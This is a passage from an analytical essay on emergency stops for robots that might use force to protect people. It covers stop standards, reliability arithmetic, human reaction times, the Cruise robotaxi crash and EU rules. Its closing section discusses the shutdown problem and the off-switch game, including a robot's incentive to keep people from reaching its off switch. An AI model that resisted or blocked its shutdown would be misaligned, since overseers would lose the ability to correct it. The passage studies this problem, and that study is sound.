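The controller then makes the motor drives stop supplying the current that turns the motors. Engineers call this safe torque off. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, the motor then coasts to a stop, and outside forces can affect how long that takes. A wheel on a level floor soon stops, but a raised arm falls. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, points out that vertical machine parts without brakes can also drop. Many robots therefore have brakes that electricity holds open and springs close when the power is lost.

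According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the emergency button on its mobile robots cuts the power and engages spring-applied brakes. To restart the robot, somebody has to release every emergency button and then press a separate restart button, so releasing a button can't by itself set the robot moving.

The main international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, which would include any mode where a care robot defends someone. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people. The robot must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset itself must not restart the robot.

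The standard also allows designers to use an emergency stop to supplement other safeguards, but not to replace them. Leuze explains that this is because a person has to trigger the stop. Unlike a fence, it doesn't protect a worker who hasn't noticed the danger.

The standard also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that nobody has to think about its effects before pressing the button. This is easy for a saw, because a still blade is almost always safer than a moving one, but much harder for a robot balancing on two legs beside a child. The standard doesn't apply to machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk. ISO has been reviewing the standard since October 2025.

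### The three stop categories

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three ways to stop a machine defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment because no software has to manage it, but the motors can't help slow the machine. A category 1 stop can use the motors as brakes, or move an arm to a better position first, but the motors must keep working properly for a little longer. Designers can guard against a fault by setting a time limit after which the power goes off anyway. After a category 2 stop, the robot can hold its position and resume quickly, but its motors are still live, so a fault could make it move again.

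ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, part of a manual for robot arms, follows this rule. The emergency stop on these arms uses category 1 unless the owner changes it to category 0. The protective stop, which safety sensors trigger, can also use category 2. The ISO rule is a problem for two-legged robots because it doesn't let an emergency stop use category 2, which would keep them standing.

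### What a reliability figure covers

The same manual lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop, or 2.87 in every 100 million hours. A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the stop from working when somebody needed it. A year has 8,760 hours, so for a robot in continuous use the figure is

2.87 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 ≈ 0.00025 failures a year

That is about one failure every 4,000 years for a single robot, or 2.5 a year across 10,000 robots. The protective stop's failure rate is about six times higher, or roughly 16 failures a year across the same 10,000 robots.

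The manual also gives these rates as grades. The emergency stop has performance level e, the highest of five, and safety integrity level 3. Both grades require fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Its circuits are "category 4", which means that a single fault can't disable the stop and that the system detects faults before enough of them build up to do so. These circuit categories are unrelated to the stop categories.

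A broken stop does harm only when somebody needs it, so not all of these failures would injure someone. If a failure goes unnoticed for a month on average, and people need each robot's button once a year, a press would fail about once every five years across the fleet. More presses would fail if failures went unnoticed for longer, so owners have good reason to test the button regularly.

The figure covers only the chain that starts when somebody presses the button and ends when the motors lose their turning force or the robot completes a controlled halt. It doesn't account for somebody pressing too late or not at all, what the robot did before it stopped, or any harm the stop itself causes.

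It also doesn't count mistakes about who is attacking whom. The hypothetical attack detector in the discussion of false alarms mistook one harmless scene in 1,000 for an attack. If it judged one harmless scene an hour, it would raise false alarms about 35,000 times as often as the emergency stop failed. A company could therefore advertise an extremely reliable stop on a robot that regularly mistakes harmless scenes for attacks.

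### Stopping a robot by radio

An employee in a control room can't reach the button on the robot, so she needs a remote one. Its transmitter repeatedly sends a message that the robot may continue, and the robot stops when the messages no longer arrive. Pressing the button ends the messages. The robot also stops if the transmitter's battery runs out or a thick wall blocks the signal, whereas a button that sent a "stop" command would not work in those cases.

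The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. The designer has to choose that time, and a shorter wait causes more needless stops.

Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and each has a 1% chance of getting lost. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will halt needlessly about 86 times a day. With a limit of three, that falls to about once a day, and with a limit of five, to about once in 30 years. But a limit of five means waiting half a second, and a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second would travel 75 centimetres before it began to stop.

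The calculation that predicts so few needless halts assumes that messages get lost independently of one another. In a real building, a robot that enters a lift may lose every message for ten seconds. A robot with a short limit cannot distinguish this loss from an employee pressing the button, so it has to stop in both cases. An attacker could therefore use a radio jammer to halt a robot that was defending someone.

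Unnecessary stops can also be dangerous. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for a four-legged robot, advises against using the emergency stop for routine stops because repeated use can make the robot lose stability.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A machine's "safe state" is the condition it should enter when it stops, in which it should endanger nobody. For most factory machines, the safe state is to be off. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when it loses power.

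A humanoid robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of a safety engineering firm warned in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026. The report describes humanoids that weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt by a humanoid. This is only partly reassuring, because many of these robots still work behind barriers or have barely entered workplaces.

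An 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor would release about 700 joules in a fall, roughly twice the energy of a school drone ramming someone at 60 miles an hour. The robot's bulk would spread out some of that energy, but the fall could still seriously injure an older person on the floor beside it.

Manufacturers have tried several ways to reduce the danger of falls. Neura Robotics told the Journal that its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit 5, which watches for people and moves away, stops or lowers itself into a seated position when they come near. Lowering itself this way before the power goes off would fit a category 1 emergency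 stop well, but the robot needs a second or two and working legs, and a faulty leg may be the reason somebody pressed the button. Dexmate avoids legs altogether and puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the weight low. The care robot in the flat also has wheels, so it is less likely to fall, though its arms can still drop.

Four legs reduce the danger of an emergency stop but don't remove it. Rainbow Robotics' four-legged robot has two emergency controls. The button on its back makes the joints resist movement, like shock absorbers, and the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors, but the manual warns that "power off does not immediately mean fully safe". The legs don't lock, so on stairs or a slippery floor the robot can slide or roll into someone.

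It also tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground, and more on slopes. The distance depends mainly on speed:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the rate of slowing. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs about 0.7 metres to stop. At twice that speed it needs about 2.6 metres, because the braking distance quadruples. Neither figure includes the distance the robot travels while a person reacts. In the flat, the robot starts two metres from the woman and her attacker, so it could reach them before it stops, even if someone reacts promptly.

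*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. In a talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained that humanoids lacked even a basic emergency stop and that none could safely share a space with people. She argued that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping away from people and objects, but humanoids are useful because they touch things. This difficulty is worse for a robot that defends people, because it has to touch a person who is resisting.

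ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance themselves. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, meaning the committee is still reviewing the text. According to the Journal, ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. It will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't apply to a humanoid in somebody's home. ISO refers manufacturers of other mobile robots to existing standards such as ISO 13482.

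### A robot that stops while holding a casualty

Suppose the robot is carrying the unconscious woman out of the burning flat when a firefighter sees it stagger and presses the emergency stop. If its arms lose power and have no brakes, it drops her. From a height of one metre, she would hit the floor at about 10 miles an hour. If the arms have brakes, they lock around her and keep her in the room as it fills with smoke.

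*Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a robot with locks of this kind from the Californian company Satyress. It has four legs and a humanlike upper body, and is designed for wildfires and disaster zones. Satyress says brakes and pin locks will immobilise it if a system fails. The robot is still in development, and some people online suspect it is an art project, so it is weak evidence of how rescue robots will behave, but it does show the problem with a single safe state. Locking every joint makes sense when the robot is holding a chainsaw, one of the tools in its publicity pictures, but could kill an injured person trapped in its arms.

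A controlled stop seems better, because the robot could lower the woman to the floor and open its arms before cutting the power. But on a staircase she might roll down the steps, and next to a fire she might burn. The robot would have to recognise where it was and choose a suitable way to stop, using the same software whose mistake may have led the firefighter to press the button.

A simpler safeguard is a mechanical release that lets a rescuer open the arms by hand when the power is off. It would support the rule in ISO 13850 that an emergency stop must not prevent the release of trapped people. The release would have to lower her slowly, because a lever that made both arms go limp would drop her, as a power cut would. It also helps only if a rescuer is there to use it.

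### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco shows how a machine can do serious harm while trying to reach a safe state. At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

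The taxi had no passengers. It had been waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman walked into the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The times below are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing while the taxi is accelerating |
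| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
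| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a restricted mode, and the taxi begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The Nissan's driver hit her first and fled, but the taxi could also have avoided or reduced the harm at several points. It had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The software also calculated paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but didn't account for that possibility. The taxi's camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, and then the software lost track of her. If the taxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her.

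After a minor side collision, pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. The taxi's software misclassified this crash as a side impact. The taxi's body had largely hidden the woman from its laser sensors just before it hit her, so the software had poor information about where she was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb but failed to identify this. It then dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify them as part of a person.

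The manoeuvre was supposed to put the taxi into a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term only means a stable, stopped condition, not necessarily the least dangerous one. The taxi had already stopped beside the kerb, and if it had stayed there, the woman would not have been injured a second time.

No human operator could have prevented the taxi from starting again, because it did so after a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The wheel slip caused by the woman's trapped body probably did more than the staff to limit the harm. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

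Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before it moved again. This rule would resemble the deliberate reset in ISO 13850. Cars would block roads more often while they waited, and Cruise was already in conflict with city officials over congestion and interference with emergency vehicles. Still, blocking traffic for a few minutes is much better than risking dragging someone under a car. The woman would not have been safe even if the taxi had stayed still, because she would have remained trapped underneath until rescuers freed her.

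The investigators found no hardware or software failure, meaning that every part worked as designed. This crash would therefore not have counted as a failure in a reliability figure like the one for Doosan's emergency stop. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving system and estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 taxis each drove 40,000 miles a year, such collisions would happen between about four times a year and once every two or three years. Cruise changed the software so that the taxi would have stayed still in the October crash.

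In early communications with some regulators, Cruise reported that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman but didn't mention that it then dragged her, according to documents that Fortune (2024) describes. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of that omission, and two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. The omission matters for safety as well as honesty, because regulators can't demand a better safe state if they don't know that the existing one injured someone.

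### The European rules on stopping

The Machinery Regulation will replace the European Union's older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Like ISO 13850, it requires an emergency stop that works at all times and supplements other safeguards. The stop must be easy to see and reach, and must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or let someone trigger them, which could include a robot kneeling or opening its arms. Designers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

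If the power or network connection fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding. For a robot carrying a casualty, that seems to rule out arms that go limp. The emergency stop section doesn't apply to the "travelling function", which has its own rules on braking, so a care robot's wheels and arms may have to meet different requirements.

Where remote supervision of an autonomous mobile machine is relevant, the regulation also restricts the supervisor to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. If a care robot came under this rule, an employee watching its camera could apparently stop it from shoving someone but could not order it to shove. To let the employee control the arms, the company would have to provide a separate remote control.

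The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make it possible for people to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't define a safe state for a robot that is holding a person.

The European Union changed the timetable with its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some AI systems for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which these duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect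 of these requirements will depend on wording the Commission has not yet settled.

Many robots may fall outside the new requirements. According to a British government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing, and only if the machine is of a type for which the law provides outside assessment. The British government expects few machines to qualify at present. A care robot that goes on sale in 2027 will have to meet the general rules on stopping, but the machinery version of Article 14 may not exist by then.

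## The person at the switch

Every reliability figure for an emergency stop starts when somebody presses the button. Before that, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to stop the robot and reach the button. After pressing it, they have to wait for the robot to halt. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) divides the time in a similar way, into human perception, decision and movement, followed by the delays of the controller and the brakes. The person can therefore be treated as a component of the emergency stop, with a speed and a failure rate.

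The button rarely fails: at the rate in Doosan's manual, and if faults go unnoticed for a month on average, about one press in 50,000 would do nothing. If the neighbour gets each of her five steps right 99% of the time, she gets all five right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). She therefore fails in roughly one emergency in 20, more than 2,000 times as often as the button. The 99% is an assumption, and probably a generous one for somebody who has just walked in on a knife fight. Buying a better button would therefore do almost nothing to make the emergency stop more dependable.

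### How far the robot travels first

While the person reacts, the robot keeps moving. If v is its speed, t is the person's time and b is the distance it needs to stop after the press, it travels

d = vt + b

If a person takes 1.5 seconds to press the button, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second with a stopping distance of 1 metre travels 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25 metres before it stops. The woman in the flat is two metres from the robot, so somebody would have to press the button within 0.67 seconds to stop it in time.

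The 1.5 seconds is a guess, but researchers measured reaction times in the 1980s, when technicians often had to stand within reach of factory robots to program them. The experiments used slow arms and few volunteers. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, tested nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times and overshot the target three times. The men had to hit a palm button when it overshot. With the arm moving at 15 centimetres a second, they took about 0.40 seconds on average, and it overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres a second, they took about 0.25 seconds, presumably because the overrun was easier to see, but the arm still went 10.9 centimetres too far.

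In a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto's team, described by Helander and colleagues, participants pressed a button to raise a robot's arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop it, and somebody two standard deviations slower would have taken 1.42 seconds. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) states that the 11 participants only had to let go of the button they were holding, although in the shorter paper they pressed a stop button.

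With these times in place of the guess, and the same speed and stopping distance, the robot in the flat would travel as follows.

| Person's time | Source of the time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | Helander and colleagues, fast arm | 1.4 m |
| 0.40 s | Helander and colleagues, slow arm | 1.6 m |
| 0.53 s | Sugimoto's team, average | 1.8 m |
| 1.42 s | Sugimoto's team, slow response | 3.1 m |
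| 1.50 s | Assumption | 3.25 m |

So 1.5 seconds is close to a slow response in the laboratory, and an average response would stop the robot just short of the couple. But the laboratory task was easier than a real emergency. The nine men had practised, knew that an overrun was coming and had nothing else to do. They also did not have to work out what the movement meant, because any overrun counted as dangerous. A neighbour who sees a robot reaching for a man has to decide whether it is attacking him or protecting someone from him. The reviewers at Kenwood High School needed one or two minutes to answer an easier question.

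She may also be nowhere near the button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed the hand movement separately. Twelve men held a control box, lifted their fingers from a touch pad when a robot arm moved erratically, and pressed an emergency button on the same box. The movement took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position, and large buttons on the front were quickest. For longer reaches, Helander and colleagues suggest Fitts' law:

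T = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the button, S is its size and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. A hand 30 centimetres from a 4-centimetre button needs 0.21 to 0.36 seconds to reach it. That short reach time doesn't help a neighbour who is three metres from a robot whose only button is on its back. She needs two seconds just to walk to the robot, and she has to approach a machine she is afraid of.

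Slowing the robot down gives people more time to react, but they may cancel that gain by standing closer. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked people to stand as near as they safely could to an approaching robot arm. When the arm moved at 46 centimetres a second, the median distance was 19.5 centimetres. At 14 centimetres a second it was 1.3 centimetres, a gap the arm could cross in a tenth of a second. The participants were students in a university laboratory, who may have trusted the experimenter not to let the robot hit them.

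Recent studies have looked more at how people feel about robots than at how fast people can stop them. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2025 virtual-reality experiment with 56 people, surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed. In *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026), a mobile robot's speed and path affected perceived safety more overall than the height of its shelf did. Neither result can replace the times in the table, so the best figures for a humanoid in a home still come from people stopping slow factory arms about 40 years ago.

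### Watching for something that rarely happens

How quickly a person stops a robot depends on her attention as well as her reflexes. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers as they monitored a robot while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding, the light was dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended that robots without a dead-man switch, which halts the machine when a person lets go, move no faster than 17 centimetres a second near people. The American standard's limit was 25.

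A person may also miss the movement completely. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that this could be the main problem, given how much else a technician has to attend to. Helander and colleagues therefore count two ways to get hurt, a late response and a wrong decision that nothing is the matter. They model the decision with signal detection theory, which treats the watcher as choosing how much evidence to demand before pressing. Leaving out any reward for correct decisions, the best threshold is

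β = ((1 − p)/p) × (c/b)

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous, c is the cost of a needless stop and b is the cost of missing a real danger. β is how many times likelier the watcher's evidence has to be if the movement is dangerous than if it is safe.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If one movement in ten is dangerous, which is roughly the rate in the laboratory, β is 0.09 and the watcher should press at the slightest doubt. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, β is about 100. An employee watching a care robot this safe would be right to demand over 1,000 times as much evidence as the volunteers did, even before boredom sets in. In practice, people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. But Helander and colleagues warn that pressure from employers to keep a production line moving may make workers too reluctant to press.

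The theory also assumes that the person at the switch is watching. The arm in the laboratory went wrong every seven to ten movements, which left little chance to get bored, so the reaction times don't show how quickly someone would respond in the eighth hour of a quiet night shift.

One employee may have to look after many robots, since a company saves little by paying one person to watch each of them. If she has 20 camera feeds and looks at each for three seconds, she sees any one robot once a minute. The robots could instead alert her when they need attention, but the alarms would sometimes have to wait. Suppose each robot raises an alarm once an hour, at random, and each alarm takes her 30 seconds to check. With 20 robots, an alarm waits about 3 seconds on average. With 50 it waits about 11 seconds, and with 100 about 75. The delay grows much faster than the number of robots because she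 has less free time to catch up, and with 100 robots she is busy 83% of the time. The company could shorten the queue by making the robots report less, but then more attacks would go unreported.

### The wrong button, or one that does nothing

Some people react in time but press the wrong control. Helander and Karwan summarise a 1979 Swedish study of 15 accidents among 270 robots over two and a half years, or one for every 45 robot-years. "Pushing the wrong controls" was a common cause. They then visited an American factory where two models of welding robot did similar work but had handheld controllers with very different layouts, which the operators found confusing. The workplace had no safety gates or pressure-sensitive mats, and the painted line that marked the robots' reach had faded.

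A family with two brands of care robot could have the same trouble with their controllers, and a visitor who has never seen either would have more trouble.

Someone else may press a switch at the wrong moment. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, lists a typical accident in which a worker tripped a robot's power switch while a colleague was servicing the robot, and its arm struck the colleague's hand. A button may also do nothing. In 2019, a woman pressed a button on a security robot to report a fight, but the button was disconnected. A disconnected button can be worse than no button, because the person who presses it may stop looking for other help.

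People also misread robots that are standing still. Helander and Karwan list several reasons a factory robot might have stopped: somebody pressed the emergency button or the pause control, a part failed, the software is waiting for some condition, or the job is finished. These look much alike from outside, and a robot that is only waiting may start again when somebody steps in front of it. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* cites a study of 170 cases in which three problems accounted for 145: sudden unprogrammed starts, machines that nobody had stopped, and uncontrolled movement. Anyone pulling a person away from a motionless robot needs to know why it has stopped.

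### Trusting a robot that has already failed

A person can have a working stop button within reach, see the robot make a mistake, and still let it carry on. Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency evacuation in which a robot showed people where to go. Participants followed it even when they had seen it fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that this astonished the researchers, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that participants saw the robot as an "authority figure" under time pressure. Participants stopped trusting it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

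Following directions is different from failing to press a button, and nobody in the experiment had the job of supervising the robot. Still, the result counts against the common hope that people who have seen a care robot make mistakes in the kitchen will be quick to stop it in a crisis. The contrast with the simulations is also a reason to be cautious about surveys, since people who calmly say they would overrule a robot may not do so in a room full of smoke. The Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system, so they had even less reason to doubt it.

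Ayanna Howard, then a professor at Georgia Tech, argued that designers should make robots reduce people's trust when that trust is dangerous. A care robot could announce that it isn't sure who is attacking whom. That would help a supervisor who has time to listen, though it might also encourage the attacker.

### Two humanoids that kicked people

On 7 September 2026 a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, in eastern China, kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hand. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the engineer started the robot's program, and a few seconds later it turned on him with fast movements. He recovered the controller and moved away unhurt, and the robot finished with what looked like a martial arts bow.

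Nobody has established the cause. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press, however, reports that they had not publicly announced a cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and mentions only an apparent malfunction. The accounts also disagree about whether the first or second kick hit the controller. The bow suggests that the robot may still have been running a programmed routine and that the engineer simply stood too close, but that is a guess from a video. As adn Noticias points out, the footage doesn't show that the robot meant to attack him.

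Whatever the cause, the kick left the engineer without his controller just when he needed it. A radio stop that halts the robot when "continue" messages cease might not have helped, because a controller on the floor can keep sending them while its battery lasts. A dead-man switch would have stopped the robot as soon as the controller left his hand.

Three months earlier, videos had spread of a Unitree G1 humanoid in a clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, that such shows use programmed moves, and that these robots are still poor at noticing sudden changes around them. If so, the robot may not have malfunctioned. According to the subtitle of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During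 Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers claim that it worked "as intended", but the article doesn't identify them. It is also unclear whether anybody at the show was holding a stop button.

The force of the kick is also uncertain. Prada says the robot weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joints produce over 100 newton metres of torque, while Lim puts the kick at about 100 newtons. A 10-kilogram object exerts about that much force just by resting on the ground, and a swinging leg could easily hit harder.

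NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that the boy's mother complained that staff were slow to react, and East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes footage in which no adult seems to check on him straight away. Faster staff could have comforted him sooner, but they could hardly have stopped the kick after it began, because a raised leg is a normal part of a kung fu show. The time to press the button was when the boy stepped forward, while the robot was still performing as expected.

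NDTV also describes a robot that fell over at a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before and kept kicking as the performers backed away. A person with a stop button would have had a much better chance to use it there, because the danger continued after everybody could see it.

### What a person can stop in time

Whether a human stop can prevent an injury depends mainly on how long the harm takes after its first clear sign.

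| What the robot does | Time to act | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shoves, kicks or snaps a wrist | Often under half a second | Prevent the next blow, but rarely the first |
| Crosses two metres at walking pace | 0.67 seconds | Stop it if they are ready, with a hand on the button |
| Drags or carries somebody the wrong way | Several seconds | Shorten the harm, and sometimes prevent the worst of it |
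| Pins somebody down | Seconds to minutes | Usually stop it, if they are present and understand what is happening |

The times for dragging and pinning are rough estimates. The Cruise taxi fits the third row. Nobody could have stopped it from starting again, but it dragged the woman for about seven seconds, and an alert operator with a direct stop control might have stopped it sooner. A school drone at 60 miles an hour belongs with the shove, since it covers about 14 metres in the 0.53 seconds that Sugimoto's participants needed.

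Designers can move some harms down the table by making the robot slower. But at Beauchamp's 17 centimetres a second, the care robot would take about 12 seconds to cross the two metres to the woman, and the man could stab her many times before it arrived. The robot could instead cross the room quickly and then move its arms slowly, which would give the neighbour time to interrupt a hold that was going wrong, but a man with a knife could easily move faster than those arms.

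## Emergency stops on a robot that protects people

A company can cite the off switch as a good reason to let its care robots use force to defend people only if the switch would keep the robots' mistakes from becoming serious. For that, somebody has to notice a mistake in time, judge the scene better than the robot did and reach a switch that works. The people in the room also have to be safer once the robot has stopped.

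Under ISO 13850 and the American rules on autonomous weapons, such a switch supplements other safeguards. The company would instead use it to make up for robot judgement that would be too unreliable without it.

### Pushes, restraints, pepper spray and gunshots

How well the argument works depends on the kind of force. The answers in this table come from reasoning about how each kind works, not from tests.

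| Force | Can somebody notice in time? | Would they judge better than the robot? | Can they reach a switch? | Are people safer afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Rarely | They have almost no time to judge | Only with a hand already on it | The push is usually over |
| Restraint | Usually | Often, if they can question both people | Yes, if somebody else is present | Only if the person in the robot's grip is harmless |
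| Pepper-spray drone | During the flight, but not once it sprays | Perhaps, from its camera | A supervisor can, but the target can't | Only if the drone lands safely and the target is harmless |
| Gunshot | Only before the robot fires | Perhaps, during a long standoff | Only before the robot fires | A stop can prevent the next shot |

An emergency stop switch can usually prevent only a second push. If the robot has a gun, the first shot may kill. A person could reliably prevent a wrongful first shot only if the robot had to get approval before firing, which is a different safeguard from a stop switch.

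The school drones in Florida have human pilots. If a drone chose its own target, a supervisor would have several seconds to recall it during its flight, but could not undo the release of pepper. Cutting the motors in mid-air would drop the two-pound drone on anyone underneath, so the emergency stop would have to trigger a controlled landing.

The argument is strongest when the robot restrains someone. If the robot pins the man's arms for a minute, the neighbour can look for the knife and ask the woman what happened. The neighbour then has more information than the robot had when it grabbed him.

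Even then, the switch can do more harm than good. Suppose the robot restrains 100 people and 91 of them are attackers, the same accuracy as the double alarm described earlier. If bystanders stop 60% of the wrongful restraints and 10% of the rightful ones, they free about five innocent people and nine attackers. If the robot improves so that 99 of the 100 are attackers, the same bystanders free fewer than one innocent person and about ten attackers. As the robot becomes more accurate, a larger share of the stops will be mistakes unless the people at the switch also get better at judging when to press it.

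A working emergency stop can shorten the harm when a robot grabs an innocent person, though it doesn't make grabbing them right. A robot with such a stop therefore needs less certainty before it uses force, but only if the force is slow enough to interrupt.

### The off-switch game

A switch is also useless if the robot keeps people from reaching it, for example by standing with its button against the wall. A robot whose only aim is to save the woman has a reason to do this, even without fear or malice, because it can't save her once it is off.

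In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the engineering puzzle of designing a robot that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when this sets back their other goals.

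*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the robot unsure of what people want. In the model, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her, a value called U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can press the switch or let it go ahead. Switching off is worth 0.

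Suppose she is a perfect judge, who lets the robot act only when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its average value is

E[max(U, 0)]

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of the action, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be smaller than either, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both acting at once and switching off.

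For example, suppose the probability is 0.6 that the man is attacking the woman, which would make a push worth +10, and 0.4 that he is taking the knife away from her to protect her, which would make it worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Push at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |
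| Defer to a judge who errs 40% of the time, when the delay halves the benefit | 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 | −1.4 |

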